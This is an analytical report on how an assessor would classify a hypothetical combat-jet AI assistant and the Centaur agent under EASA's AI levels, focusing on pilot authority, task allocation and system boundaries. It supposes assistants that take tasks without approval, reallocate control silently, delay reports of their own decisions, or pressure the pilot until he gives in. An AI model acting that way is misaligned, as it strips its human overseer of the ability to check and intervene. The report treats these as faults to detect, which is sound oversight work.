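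The ATSA framework describes the human and the AI with the same cycle. Each explores the world, updates an internal model and passes part of it to the other. The team uses this combined understanding to plan and allocate functions, and its actions change the world and produce new information. Suppose a wingman's jammer fails. The assistant registers the fault and informs the pilot, and both treat the route as unprotected. They agree that the pilot will turn while the assistant redirects the other wingman. If this goes wrong, an assessor can use the cycle to find out whether the assistant missed the fault, failed to report it or reported it in a way the pilot did not notice.

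Gao and colleagues built ATSA from earlier theories rather than from trials of a working team. It is a useful guide to what an assessor should look for, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

### Measuring shared awareness

One practical way to compare the pilot's understanding of the situation with the assistant's data is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the displays and question the pilot. The assessor then extracts answers to the same questions from the assistant's data and checks both sets against the true state of the simulation. *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, a webinar on transparency and explainability, divides what a team needs to know into taskwork, agent and teamwork awareness. In a combat trial, the questions for these three types might be, in order, whether the northern radar is transmitting, whether the assistant still receives data from the second wingman, and who is directing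 the nearer wingman.

Knowing who is directing a wingman matters most at Level 2B. With a predefined pattern, the pilot can work this out from the rules, but with a dynamic pattern the pilot must have noticed the latest change.

Agreement between the pilot and the assistant would be a poor measure on its own, because both can be wrong. Suppose the assessor asks ten yes-or-no questions. The pilot gets seven right and the assistant nine, and the assistant's one error is among the pilot's three. They agree on eight answers, but one of the eight is wrong. If that wrong answer is that a radar is silent, the mistake could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

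How to assess the machine's situation awareness is also less settled than how to assess the pilot's. Gao and colleagues point out that existing models treat situation awareness as something to measure in people, and the machine as something else they must be aware of. A stored value such as "radar off" shows what the assistant has recorded, but not whether its route planner will use the value. To test that, the assessor would have to change the value and see whether the route changes.

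Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, takes a different approach in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025). He sets out 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, for designers to apply during development. Project teams tried them on three prototypes, two for the cockpit and one for an air traffic control tower. Kirwan reports that the requirements suited designs of differing maturity and autonomy, and that the teams accepted the approach. This is evidence that designers find the list useful, but it does not establish that pilots and assistants will understand each other in flight if the requirements are met.

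One of the cockpit prototypes helps a single pilot recover from a startling event, which typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. The assistant tries to restore the pilot's awareness by directing the pilot to the instruments that matter, but the pilot remains in charge throughout. This is a good reason not to treat shared awareness as sufficient for 2B. Startle could also make shared awareness fragile in combat. In the hypothetical mission, a startled pilot might not understand the assistant's picture of the situation until the 20 seconds for choosing the shorter route had passed.

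### Reallocating tasks in real time

EASA expects the allocation pattern to be dynamic at 2B, but it is not obvious which changes make it so. EASA's boundary rule refers to what the system can readjust, so a handover that the pilot starts is compatible with 2A if the ConOps lists the task for that purpose. Without this rule, almost any assistant with an on/off switch could be classed as 2B, since even switching on an autopilot in mid-flight changes who holds a task at a moment nobody fixed in advance. An assistant that takes a task from the pilot without approval belongs at 2B or higher, because it also takes authority.

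An assistant that offers to take the second wingman and waits for an answer is harder to classify. The pilot keeps full authority, which favours 2A, but the task allocation pattern can change at any moment, which favours 2B. Under the rule on doubtful cases, the applicant should assume 2B. A developer who wanted 2A could make the pattern predefined again by listing in the ConOps which handovers the assistant may offer and when.

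A lack of task reallocation between the pilot and the assistant is weak evidence for Level 2A, because the assistant can still hold authority over the wingmen.

An assessor can observe reallocation by recording who holds each task while repeating the same scenario with pilots who behave differently. If the assessor can predict every handover from the ConOps alone, the pattern is predefined. If control of a wingman is instead handed over after 40 seconds with one pilot, after 55 with another and never with a third, the assessor has to find the cause. A switch pressed by the pilot is compatible with 2A, while a learned estimate of the pilot's condition points to 2B.

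### Two-way communication

EASA calls communication "paramount" for collaboration but not for cooperation. But a 2A system must also give informative feedback on its decisions and actions, so messages from the assistant to the pilot cannot distinguish the levels. The levels differ in what the assistant can do with the pilot's reply. At 2B, EASA expects that the end user will need explanations to collaborate, negotiate or argue.

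Suppose the assistant proposes that the nearer wingman jam a radar, and the pilot refuses because that wingman's jammer overheated earlier. A 2A assistant only has to respect the refusal, while a collaborating assistant should use the reason and propose the other wingman. An assessor can test this by giving the assistant facts that its sensors cannot provide and checking whether it uses them in its next proposal.

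A 2B system does not need speech. The pilot could mark the jammer as faulty on a touchscreen. EASA mentions natural language in its example of a virtual co-pilot, but its speech objectives apply only to systems that use speech.

The research literature does not always use EASA's vocabulary. Gao and colleagues adopt a scheme in which cooperation means resolving conflicts through negotiation, while collaboration means making many decisions jointly over a long period and developing shared rules. A supplier that cites such research to call its product "cooperative" may have built something that EASA would consider for Level 2B.

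### The shared goal

EASA clearly distinguishes helping with the pilot's own goal (2A) from pursuing a shared one (2B), but the difference is very hard to observe. The assistant may compute the same detour whether "reach the target area and return" is the pilot's goal or a joint one. The application documents are little help, because EASA has applicants list each end user's goals but does not ask for a separate list of the system's goals.

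An assessor can examine what the model optimises. If the goal in the ConOps is to reach the target but the training rewarded only survival, the assistant will tend to avoid the target. That would be a serious fault at either Level 2A or 2B, so finding it would not help the assessor choose between them. The shared goal can support a 2B classification, but the classification has to be made on other grounds.

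In Issue 02, the goal is predefined at 2B as well. The partners can negotiate how to reach it, but nothing in the text makes the goal itself negotiable. The word "shared" may suggest otherwise, and Kirwan encourages that reading when he describes future assistants as able to "form goals and decisions".

Suppose a missile damages one wingman on the way to the target. The other wingman could cover the damaged one's escape by jamming the radar, but the fighter needs that jamming to reach the target. The assistant proposes abandoning the target to save the damaged wingman.

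The proposal does not raise the AI level, because the pilot still decides. It is not evidence of collaboration either, because it concerns the goal rather than the strategy. If the assistant ended the attack by sending the jammer away on its own authority, it would exceed what Issue 02 allows at Level 2B.

An applicant could change this answer by describing the goal more broadly. If the goal were "complete the mission with acceptable losses", attacking the target would be one task under it, and dropping the target would be a change of strategy. A 2B assistant could then negotiate that change and might be allowed to make it. An authority should be wary of a goal so broad that almost any decision would serve it. It should also ask who decided how much a wingman is worth compared with a target. That judgement may belong to a commander rather than the pilot, and a model that learned it from past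 missions could apply a value nobody had approved.

A good test would be how the assistant responds when the pilot refuses its proposal. If the pilot chooses to continue the attack and the assistant goes back to supporting it, the goal has stayed fixed. If the assistant keeps holding back the jammer, or repeats its proposal every few seconds until the pilot gives in, the pilot no longer controls the goal.

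### Three mixed cases

An assistant that uses a language model may discuss the fight in fluent speech, explain its threat ranking and argue for a route. If it cannot load a route or send an order, it belongs at 1B. EASA accepts that a decision at 1B may require "some agreement on the solution method", so discussion before the decision fits that level. Kirwan likewise describes airline crews as negotiating with the HAIKU project's rerouting assistant while remaining in charge. EASA gave Proxima shared goals and dynamic task allocation as well as natural language, so Proxima's use of language alone is not a strong argument for 2B.

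EASA's speech objectives apply from Level 2, so the developer of this lower-level assistant would not have to show that it detects misunderstandings, although a misheard word could mislead the pilot just as badly. The level would rise to 2A if the pilot could say "jam that radar" and the assistant sent the order, and to 2B if the pilot could say "look after the wingmen" and the assistant decided what that required. Kirwan left language models out of his work because he understood EU law to exclude them from safety-critical systems. However, mefby reports that the draft of Issue 03 explicitly includes them, so such an assistant may soon have its own guidance.

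The opposite case is an assistant that reallocates tasks silently. If it clearly displays who is directing each wingman, and the pilot can take a wingman back at once, it is at 2B, because a display can serve as communication. If the display does not change either, the pilot may believe they are still directing a wingman that the assistant has taken over. The pilot cannot intervene in a decision they do not know about, and EASA requires the ability to intervene at both 2A and 2B, so this version exceeds Level 2. It does not fit 3A properly either, since the pilot at that level relies on alerts. The developer could bring it back to 2B by adding a clear notice and a control to reverse the change, or to 2A by letting only the pilot start a handover.

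The last assistant estimates the pilot's workload but follows a fixed allocation pattern. It uses the estimate to time its messages, holding routine reports about the wingmen until the pilot has finished a hard turn. It is Level 2A if it carries out tasks under the pilot's direction, and Level 1 if it only informs or advises. Modelling the pilot is typical of Proxima, but EASA does not include it in the definition of collaboration.

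The timing of messages can affect the classification. Suppose the assistant redirects a wingman during a turn and delays the report by ten seconds because it estimates that the pilot's workload is high. The pilot may then learn of the decision too late to check it, which reduces the pilot's authority even though no task has been transferred. To stay at Level 2A, the developer could exempt reports of the assistant's own decisions from any delay. If the workload estimate could also trigger a transfer of tasks, Level 2B would be the safer classification.

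### The debate over AI teammates

Researchers disagree on whether a machine can be a teammate. Gao and colleagues think it can. They describe ordinary automation as a subordinate that works within its program, and autonomous AI as closer to a teammate because it can learn, generalise and adapt to a situation. They cite studies in which mixed teams of people and machines outperformed teams of only people or only machines, especially in open-ended tasks with high uncertainty. But they cite other findings that situation awareness can suffer in mixed teams, and they warn against copying methods from human teamwork without adapting them.

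Their account does not fully fit Issue 02. They expect collaboration to improve as people and AI learn together and the AI evolves. Under Issue 02, developers freeze the model at approval, so only the pilot can adapt between updates. The definition of a team that they quote also requires "shared and valued goals". A route planner can optimize for a goal that its developer specified, but it is doubtful that the planner values that goal.

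*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) describes a sceptical view of the systems already in use, which is that they are "just more automation" because the human remains in command. Kirwan (2025) places the point where this may stop being true between 2A and 2B, since today's civil cockpits have nothing like a 2B system. EASA partly agrees, as it expects a medium change in how people interact with the system at both 1B and 2A, but a high one at 2B.

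Kirwan is more sceptical about the machines themselves. He sees no understanding or mind behind current AI, and he worries that users of language models can feel as if they are dealing with a person. Halldale reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, demanded sole human authority. That would rule out 2B however capable the system became.

An authority can classify an assistant without settling this debate, because Level 2B depends on what the system can do. Calling the assistant a teammate may still affect safety, because a pilot who thinks of it that way may assume it has noticed what a human colleague would, such as hesitation in another pilot's voice. Researchers could test this by presenting the same assistant to some pilots as a tool and to others as a teammate, then comparing how many of its mistakes each group catches.

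EASA has become more careful with the word "teaming". When it announced the draft of Issue 03, EASA (2026) called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" instead, and its September 2026 conference paper uses almost the same phrase. According to mefby, the draft still associates 2B with a shared goal, shared situation awareness and communication, so an assessor would apparently look for the same features.

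The phrase "still predominantly responsible", used of the human at 2B in mefby's summary, could matter more. EASA states in Issue 02 that the end user remains accountable throughout Level 2. The phrase may be mefby's own, but if EASA adopted it in the final text, an applicant for 2B would have to explain who holds the remaining responsibility.

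## One level for the whole assistant or one for each function

EASA requires one AI level per system, but the functions of a combat assistant may have different levels. Suppose an air force orders a version of the hypothetical assistant that reassigns the wingmen without the pilot's approval, flies only routes the pilot has accepted and ranks threats only as advice. Classified separately, the wingman function would be 2B and the route function 2A. The threat list would be 1B if the applicant followed the rule on doubtful cases. The level of the whole assistant depends on whether the applicant presents it as one system or three.

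### The rules for a system with several functions

In its guidance on Objective CL-01, EASA assigns the level to high-level tasks, excluding work done by the pilot alone or by parts without machine learning. The level stays fixed in operation. If several levels apply, the system takes the highest one, considering its full capability.

The rule against dividing a system into small functions would apply, for example, to a learned filter in the threat function that discards false radar returns many times a second. On its own, the filter would look like Level 3B because nobody supervises it, but within the high-level task it is one step in producing a list that the pilot reads.

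Issue 02 has no matching rule against dividing an assistant into several systems. The applicant defines the system under Objective CO-03, before classification begins. EASA then tells the applicant to consider "the system as a whole", but that system is whatever the applicant has defined. An applicant could therefore get a lower level, with lighter objectives, for part of the assistant by presenting that part as a separate system.

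The assistant's three models can all belong to one system, since a system may have several constituents. The highest level applies to such a system, as it does to one that takes part in several tasks.

### The same assistant as one system and as three

| Function | What the assistant does | Level as a separate system | Level as part of one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat ranking | Lists contacts in order of danger | 1B | 2B |
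| Route | Flies a route the pilot has accepted | 2A | 2B |
| Wingmen | Reassigns tasks within limits, without approval | 2B | 2B |

Splitting the assistant into three systems, one each at Levels 1B, 2A and 2B, would increase the number of objectives. If the assistant communicates only through displays and switches, a single 2B system would face 21 objectives for the trustworthiness analysis and 30 for human factors, or 51 from these two groups. Three systems would each need their own trustworthiness analysis, for a total of 63 objectives. Human factors would add 10 objectives for the 1B system, up to 24 for the 2A system and 30 for the 2B system, bringing the total to as many as 127, although much of the evidence would overlap.

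If the assistant were split, the hardest objectives would apply only to the wingman system, so the developer would not have to build a threat list that can argue with the pilot. However, EASA does not specify whether every function of a 2B system must meet every 2B objective. An applicant with a single system could reasonably argue that HF-09, on changing the division of work in flight, does not apply to a list that never takes a task from the pilot. If the authority agreed, splitting the assistant would have less benefit.

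EASA is more flexible about criticality than about the AI level. When a system contains several machine-learning constituents, the safety analysis can give each one a different assurance level, but the AI level can't vary between them. The developer could therefore build the threat-ranking model more rigorously than the model that assigns the wingmen, even though both belong to a 2B system.

### What independence would justify a split

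The definition of a system that EASA cites for airborne equipment refers to "a specific function(s)", so three functions could be classified as one system or as three. Treating the whole fighter as one system doesn't make sense as a general rule, because adding a 2B wingman function would also raise the level of a landing camera. Nor does treating every model as its own system, since the rule on taking the highest level would then hardly ever apply.

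Issue 02 does not explain how independent two functions must be for separate classification. In its safety assessment, though, applicants must derive independence requirements for the system's architecture, and they use common mode analysis to look for a single error that could affect several parts. An authority could use the same approach to check whether one function's mistake would spread to the others.

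In the hypothetical assistant, the route and the orders to the wingmen both depend on the threat list. This dependence alone does not rule out giving each function its own level, since aircraft systems routinely use each other's data. A navigation computer, for example, relies on a satellite receiver without becoming part of it. But the route and wingman functions would need some protection against a wrong threat list, such as access to the original sensor bearings.

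A stronger reason to classify the functions together is that some of their decisions depend on each other. For example, the assistant might propose a shorter route that is safe only if a wingman jams the radar. If the wingman function can cancel the jamming without approval, it can make the route unsafe after the pilot has accepted it. The 2B function would then have changed a decision that the applicant classified at 2A.

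The functions also share one pilot's attention. Suppose that in each minute of a fight, the pilot reads the threat list six times for three seconds each, checks two proposed routes for ten seconds each, and monitors four orders to the wingmen for five seconds each. The functions take 18, 20 and 20 seconds, so each might pass a simulator trial on its own. Together they take 58 seconds, which leaves two for everything else, including flying the aircraft. Any trial meant to justify separate levels should therefore run all the functions at once.

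For these reasons, the hypothetical assistant is best classified as one system at Level 2B. A developer could make a stronger case for classifying its functions separately by having the route function plan as if no wingman were jamming, and by giving each function its own off switch. The threat list would be the easiest function to separate, especially if another company supplied it as a display that also worked on its own.

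### A learned model and a conventional autopilot

An applicant who reads the exclusion of conventional subsystems literally could claim 1B for an assistant even though the pilot has not decided anything. For example, a learned model might choose a route and send it straight to a conventional autopilot, which turns the aircraft. The applicant could argue that the model only supports a decision and that the turn is the autopilot's task. If this argument worked, few systems would ever reach 2A, because learned models almost always act through conventional equipment such as actuators and radios.

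The exclusion makes more sense if it covers only work that the conventional equipment would do the same way for anyone, such as holding a heading. Choosing the heading would still count.

To apply this reading, an assessor can trace the path from the model's output to the aircraft's movement and look for the point where the pilot decides. If the pilot must engage the autopilot before it follows the route, Level 1B is arguable. If the route takes effect without that step, the assistant is at Level 2A or higher.

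Conventional software may also sit between the model and the autopilot. If the model scores forty routes and a simple rule selects the one with the highest score, the authority should treat the selection as the model's, because the scores determine the result. Attributing the decision to the rule would mean that the model only analyses information, which would be Level 1A. A program that rejects routes too close to the ground has more influence on the result than the simple rule does. It can make the assistant safer, but it does not lower the assistant's level because it does not replace the pilot's decision.

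The exclusion matters more when the learned part only identifies radars and a conventional planner uses that information to plan the route. The planner contains no machine learning, so its task does not count towards the AI level. The level could then be 1A even though the aircraft changes course automatically because a neural network has identified a radar. This follows from the text, but it means that a low AI level does not guarantee that a person makes the decisions. The authority would have to address the automatic turn through the safety assessment and the ordinary rules for automation.

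### Letting the pilot choose how much the assistant does

A developer might give the pilot a switch with three settings: "advise", "act on approval" and "act within limits". The AI level is static, so the assistant is at 2B if any setting reaches 2B, whichever one the pilot uses.

If a squadron used "act within limits" on only one flight in fifty, 2B would describe the assistant poorly on the other 49. The rule still makes sense for design, because the pilot can select that setting in the middle of a fight. The assistant must already have everything the 2B objectives require, since the developer cannot add it then.

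To obtain a lower level, the developer would have to remove the highest setting from the approved design. Instructing pilots not to use that setting would leave the capability in place. A setting that only ground crew can unlock is a borderline case, since EASA does not explain whether "full capability" includes functions the end user cannot reach. The clearest solution would be two versions of the software, each with its own approval and level.

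The switch also creates risks that no single label describes. For example, the pilot might change from "act within limits" to "advise" just after the assistant has ordered a wingman to jam. The ConOps has to specify whether the wingman continues jamming, and the display has to show who is now directing it. Listing the division of tasks for each setting beside the overall level would help, although EASA does not ask applicants for the list in that form.

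### Wingmen with AI of their own

The hypothetical wingmen fly on conventional autopilots, but a real wingman might use its own learned tactics. If the pilot approved the order "jam the northern radar", that wingman's software would decide where to fly, when to transmit and when to retreat.

| Boundary | What the applicant classifies | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Wingmen outside the system | The assistant, which sends orders the pilot has approved | 2A for the assistant, with a separate level for the wingman's AI |
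| Wingmen inside the system | Everything from the pilot's approval to the end of the jamming | 2B if the pilot can intervene in every action, 3A if only upon an alert |

EASA's guidance defines "system" differently for different fields. In air traffic management, a functional system includes procedures and people as well as equipment. The airborne definition mentions only inter-related items and does not require them to be in the same aircraft. An applicant could therefore argue for either boundary.

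The best argument for leaving the wingmen outside is that the assistant's developer cannot justify a level for software that another company controls and may change. One company may build the assistant, another the drone and a third the drone's autonomy software. In the US programme, for example, Anduril builds one of the drones and Shield AI has supplied software that flew drones in formation.

The pilot who approves the order to the wingman has to deal with the result of choices made by both the assistant and the wingman's AI. If each developer treats the other's software as outside its own system, both applications may fail to show whether the pilot can stop the wingman in time. An authority could accept separate systems if the wingman's AI has its own classification, with the fighter pilot listed as an end user. It should also review the two ConOps together, because the pilot could learn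 little from the assistant's 2A label about a wingman that operates at 3A.

### The Centaur flights on the Gripen E

In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew a fighter with an AI agent that combined several roles. Helsing (2025) announced that its agent, Centaur, had taken control of a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June, in flights that tested it in combat beyond visual range. Helsing developed Centaur with self-play reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by competing against versions of itself.

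According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Defence Leaders' *Helsing AI Takes Flight In Company’s First Autonomous Control*, a safety pilot could take back control at any time, and a human pilot flew a second Gripen as the opponent. Saab (2025) reports three flights and describes the third, on 3 June, as a test against a real Gripen D, using live sensor data to track the target. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles between the aircraft. Canadian Defence Review's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* reports that the team also switched off command-and-control data to test how well Centaur performed without it.

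Centaur flew complex manoeuvres by itself and "cued the pilot to fire", according to the company text in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025). TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the weapons were simulated. Neither company is known to have published an EASA level for Centaur, so the levels below are an interpretation of Issue 02.

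| Task | Centaur's part | The pilot's part | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvring | Chose and flew the manoeuvres | Could take back control | 2A or 2B |
| Firing | Gave the cue | Decided whether to act on it | 1B |

The whole agent is therefore at least 2A. The pilot's ability to take back control fits both 2A and 2B, so an authority would also need to know whether the display showed what Centaur was about to do, and why, early enough for the pilot to check it. Without that evidence, the agent is 2B under the rule on doubtful cases.

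Classifying the firing cue separately would be hard to justify. In combat beyond visual range, a pilot manoeuvres largely to reach a good position for a shot and then to escape the opponent's return shot. The moment to fire therefore depends on the manoeuvre, and the same agent produced both the manoeuvre and the cue. Leaving the decision to fire with the pilot is an important limit on what Centaur can do, but it does not lower the level of the agent that flies the aircraft.

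The test flights cannot establish a level for an aircraft in service either, because a safety pilot is there to watch the agent and can give it nearly full attention. A combat pilot might use the time Centaur frees up to direct wingmen or study the threat list, and would then have less attention left to check its manoeuvres.

Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* gives a different account, in which the first two flights took place in a simulator and a pilot followed Centaur's commands on the third. If so, Centaur only gave advice and would be at Level 1B. The companies' statement that Centaur had control is better evidence, but the discrepancy shows how much the level depends on an exact description of who flew the aircraft.

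Saab and Helsing planned to analyse the data, continue training the agent and fly again later in 2025, according to Canadian Defence Review. The AI level can change between versions, so the developer would have to classify the agent again if a later version also managed the division of tasks with the pilot.

### Levels of automation in research on civil certification

Researchers in air traffic management have faced the same problem. HUCAN, a project funded by the European air traffic research partnership SESAR, looked for a way to certify highly automated systems. SESAR had proposed combining EASA's AI levels with its own six-step scale, which runs from low automation to full autonomy. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues report in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that they tried these classifications on four use cases about the flexible use of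 airspace.

They found ambiguities in classifying decision support and functions that detect or predict, the parts of the scale that matter most for a threat list. They also found that systems with several operating modes raise particular liability concerns, because control can shift between full automation and work shared with a person. They call for clear protocols and timely human intervention in such cases.

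Lanzi and colleagues conclude that authorities should certify a system for its specific operational use, which may differ by location. For the combat assistant, this might mean one approval for patrols with two wingmen and another for attacks with four. That would reflect the pilot's situation better than a static label, but it would require more approvals, and a mission could change mid-flight from the approved use to another. The proposal is a direction for research, based on a review and four early concepts, and has not been tested as an alternative to EASA's rule.

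A later paper from the project, *HUCAN* by Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, offers a more practical way to handle boundaries. It proposes an assessment cycle that developers repeat as a design matures. Developers first determine the level of automation, then agree the scope with those involved. They document the equipment, the people's tasks and all assumptions as the basis for the assessment. Next, they identify disturbances, such as slow reactions or system failures, and build critical scenarios from them.

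The order differs from EASA's, which puts the description before the classification. Repeating the cycle reduces the risk that an early guess at the level will shape the description. The critical scenarios would be especially useful for the combat assistant, because a scenario in which the wingman function cancels the jamming would quickly show that the route function depends on the jamming.

Separating out an advisory function could leave it with little scrutiny. In SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), the UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed a tool that forecasts traffic complexity for air traffic controllers. It found that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for such a tool if it only advises. Certification becomes a higher priority once a tool goes beyond advice and takes a primary role in safety-critical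 work. The review also found no clear division of responsibility if a decision informed by the tool contributes to an incident. If an air force bought the threat list as a separate product, responsibility could be similarly unclear between the list's supplier and the developer of the route function.

### The documents that would settle a dispute

Most of the evidence for settling a dispute would come from documents EASA already expects from an applicant. The table adds the interface specification, the configuration record and the simulator records, which would suit a combat assistant.

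| Document | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| System definition (CO-03), with an interface specification for the wingmen | Whether the wingmen's AI is inside the system |
| Goals and high-level tasks (CO-02) | Whether the functions serve separate tasks or parts of one task |
| ConOps (CO-04) | Which tasks the assistant may hold under each setting, and in what conditions |
| Functional analysis (CO-06) | Which parts use machine learning, and where the pilot's decision comes between a model and its effect |
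| Safety assessment (SA-01) | Whether one error could affect several functions |
| Configuration record | Which settings the pilot can reach in the approved version |
| Simulator records with every function running | Whether the pilot can check and stop the assistant at the busiest moment |

The functional analysis is probably the most useful of these for a dispute about a conventional autopilot. EASA expects applicants to break the system's functions down to the lowest level and to separate items that use machine learning from those that don't. This is consistent with the rule against slicing, because the applicant uses the breakdown to trace how the system works and still assigns the AI level to the high-level task.

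In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that authorities ask what decision or action a system may influence and what it should not be used for. It also recommended that applicants describe the intended function, operational limits and human role before discussing detailed approval routes with the authority. For a combat assistant, that early discussion should include the system boundary, because moving it after the developer has built three separate products could mean redesigning all of them.

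The authority also needs a way to check what it is told, because Lanzi and colleagues warn that technology suppliers know more about their systems' capabilities and limits than regulators or operators do. The documents may also conflict. For example, the ConOps might require the pilot to approve every order to a wingman, while the functional analysis shows that the model can send orders straight to the data link. Because the level reflects full capability, the authority should classify the assistant by what the design allows until the developer removes the model's direct access to the data link.
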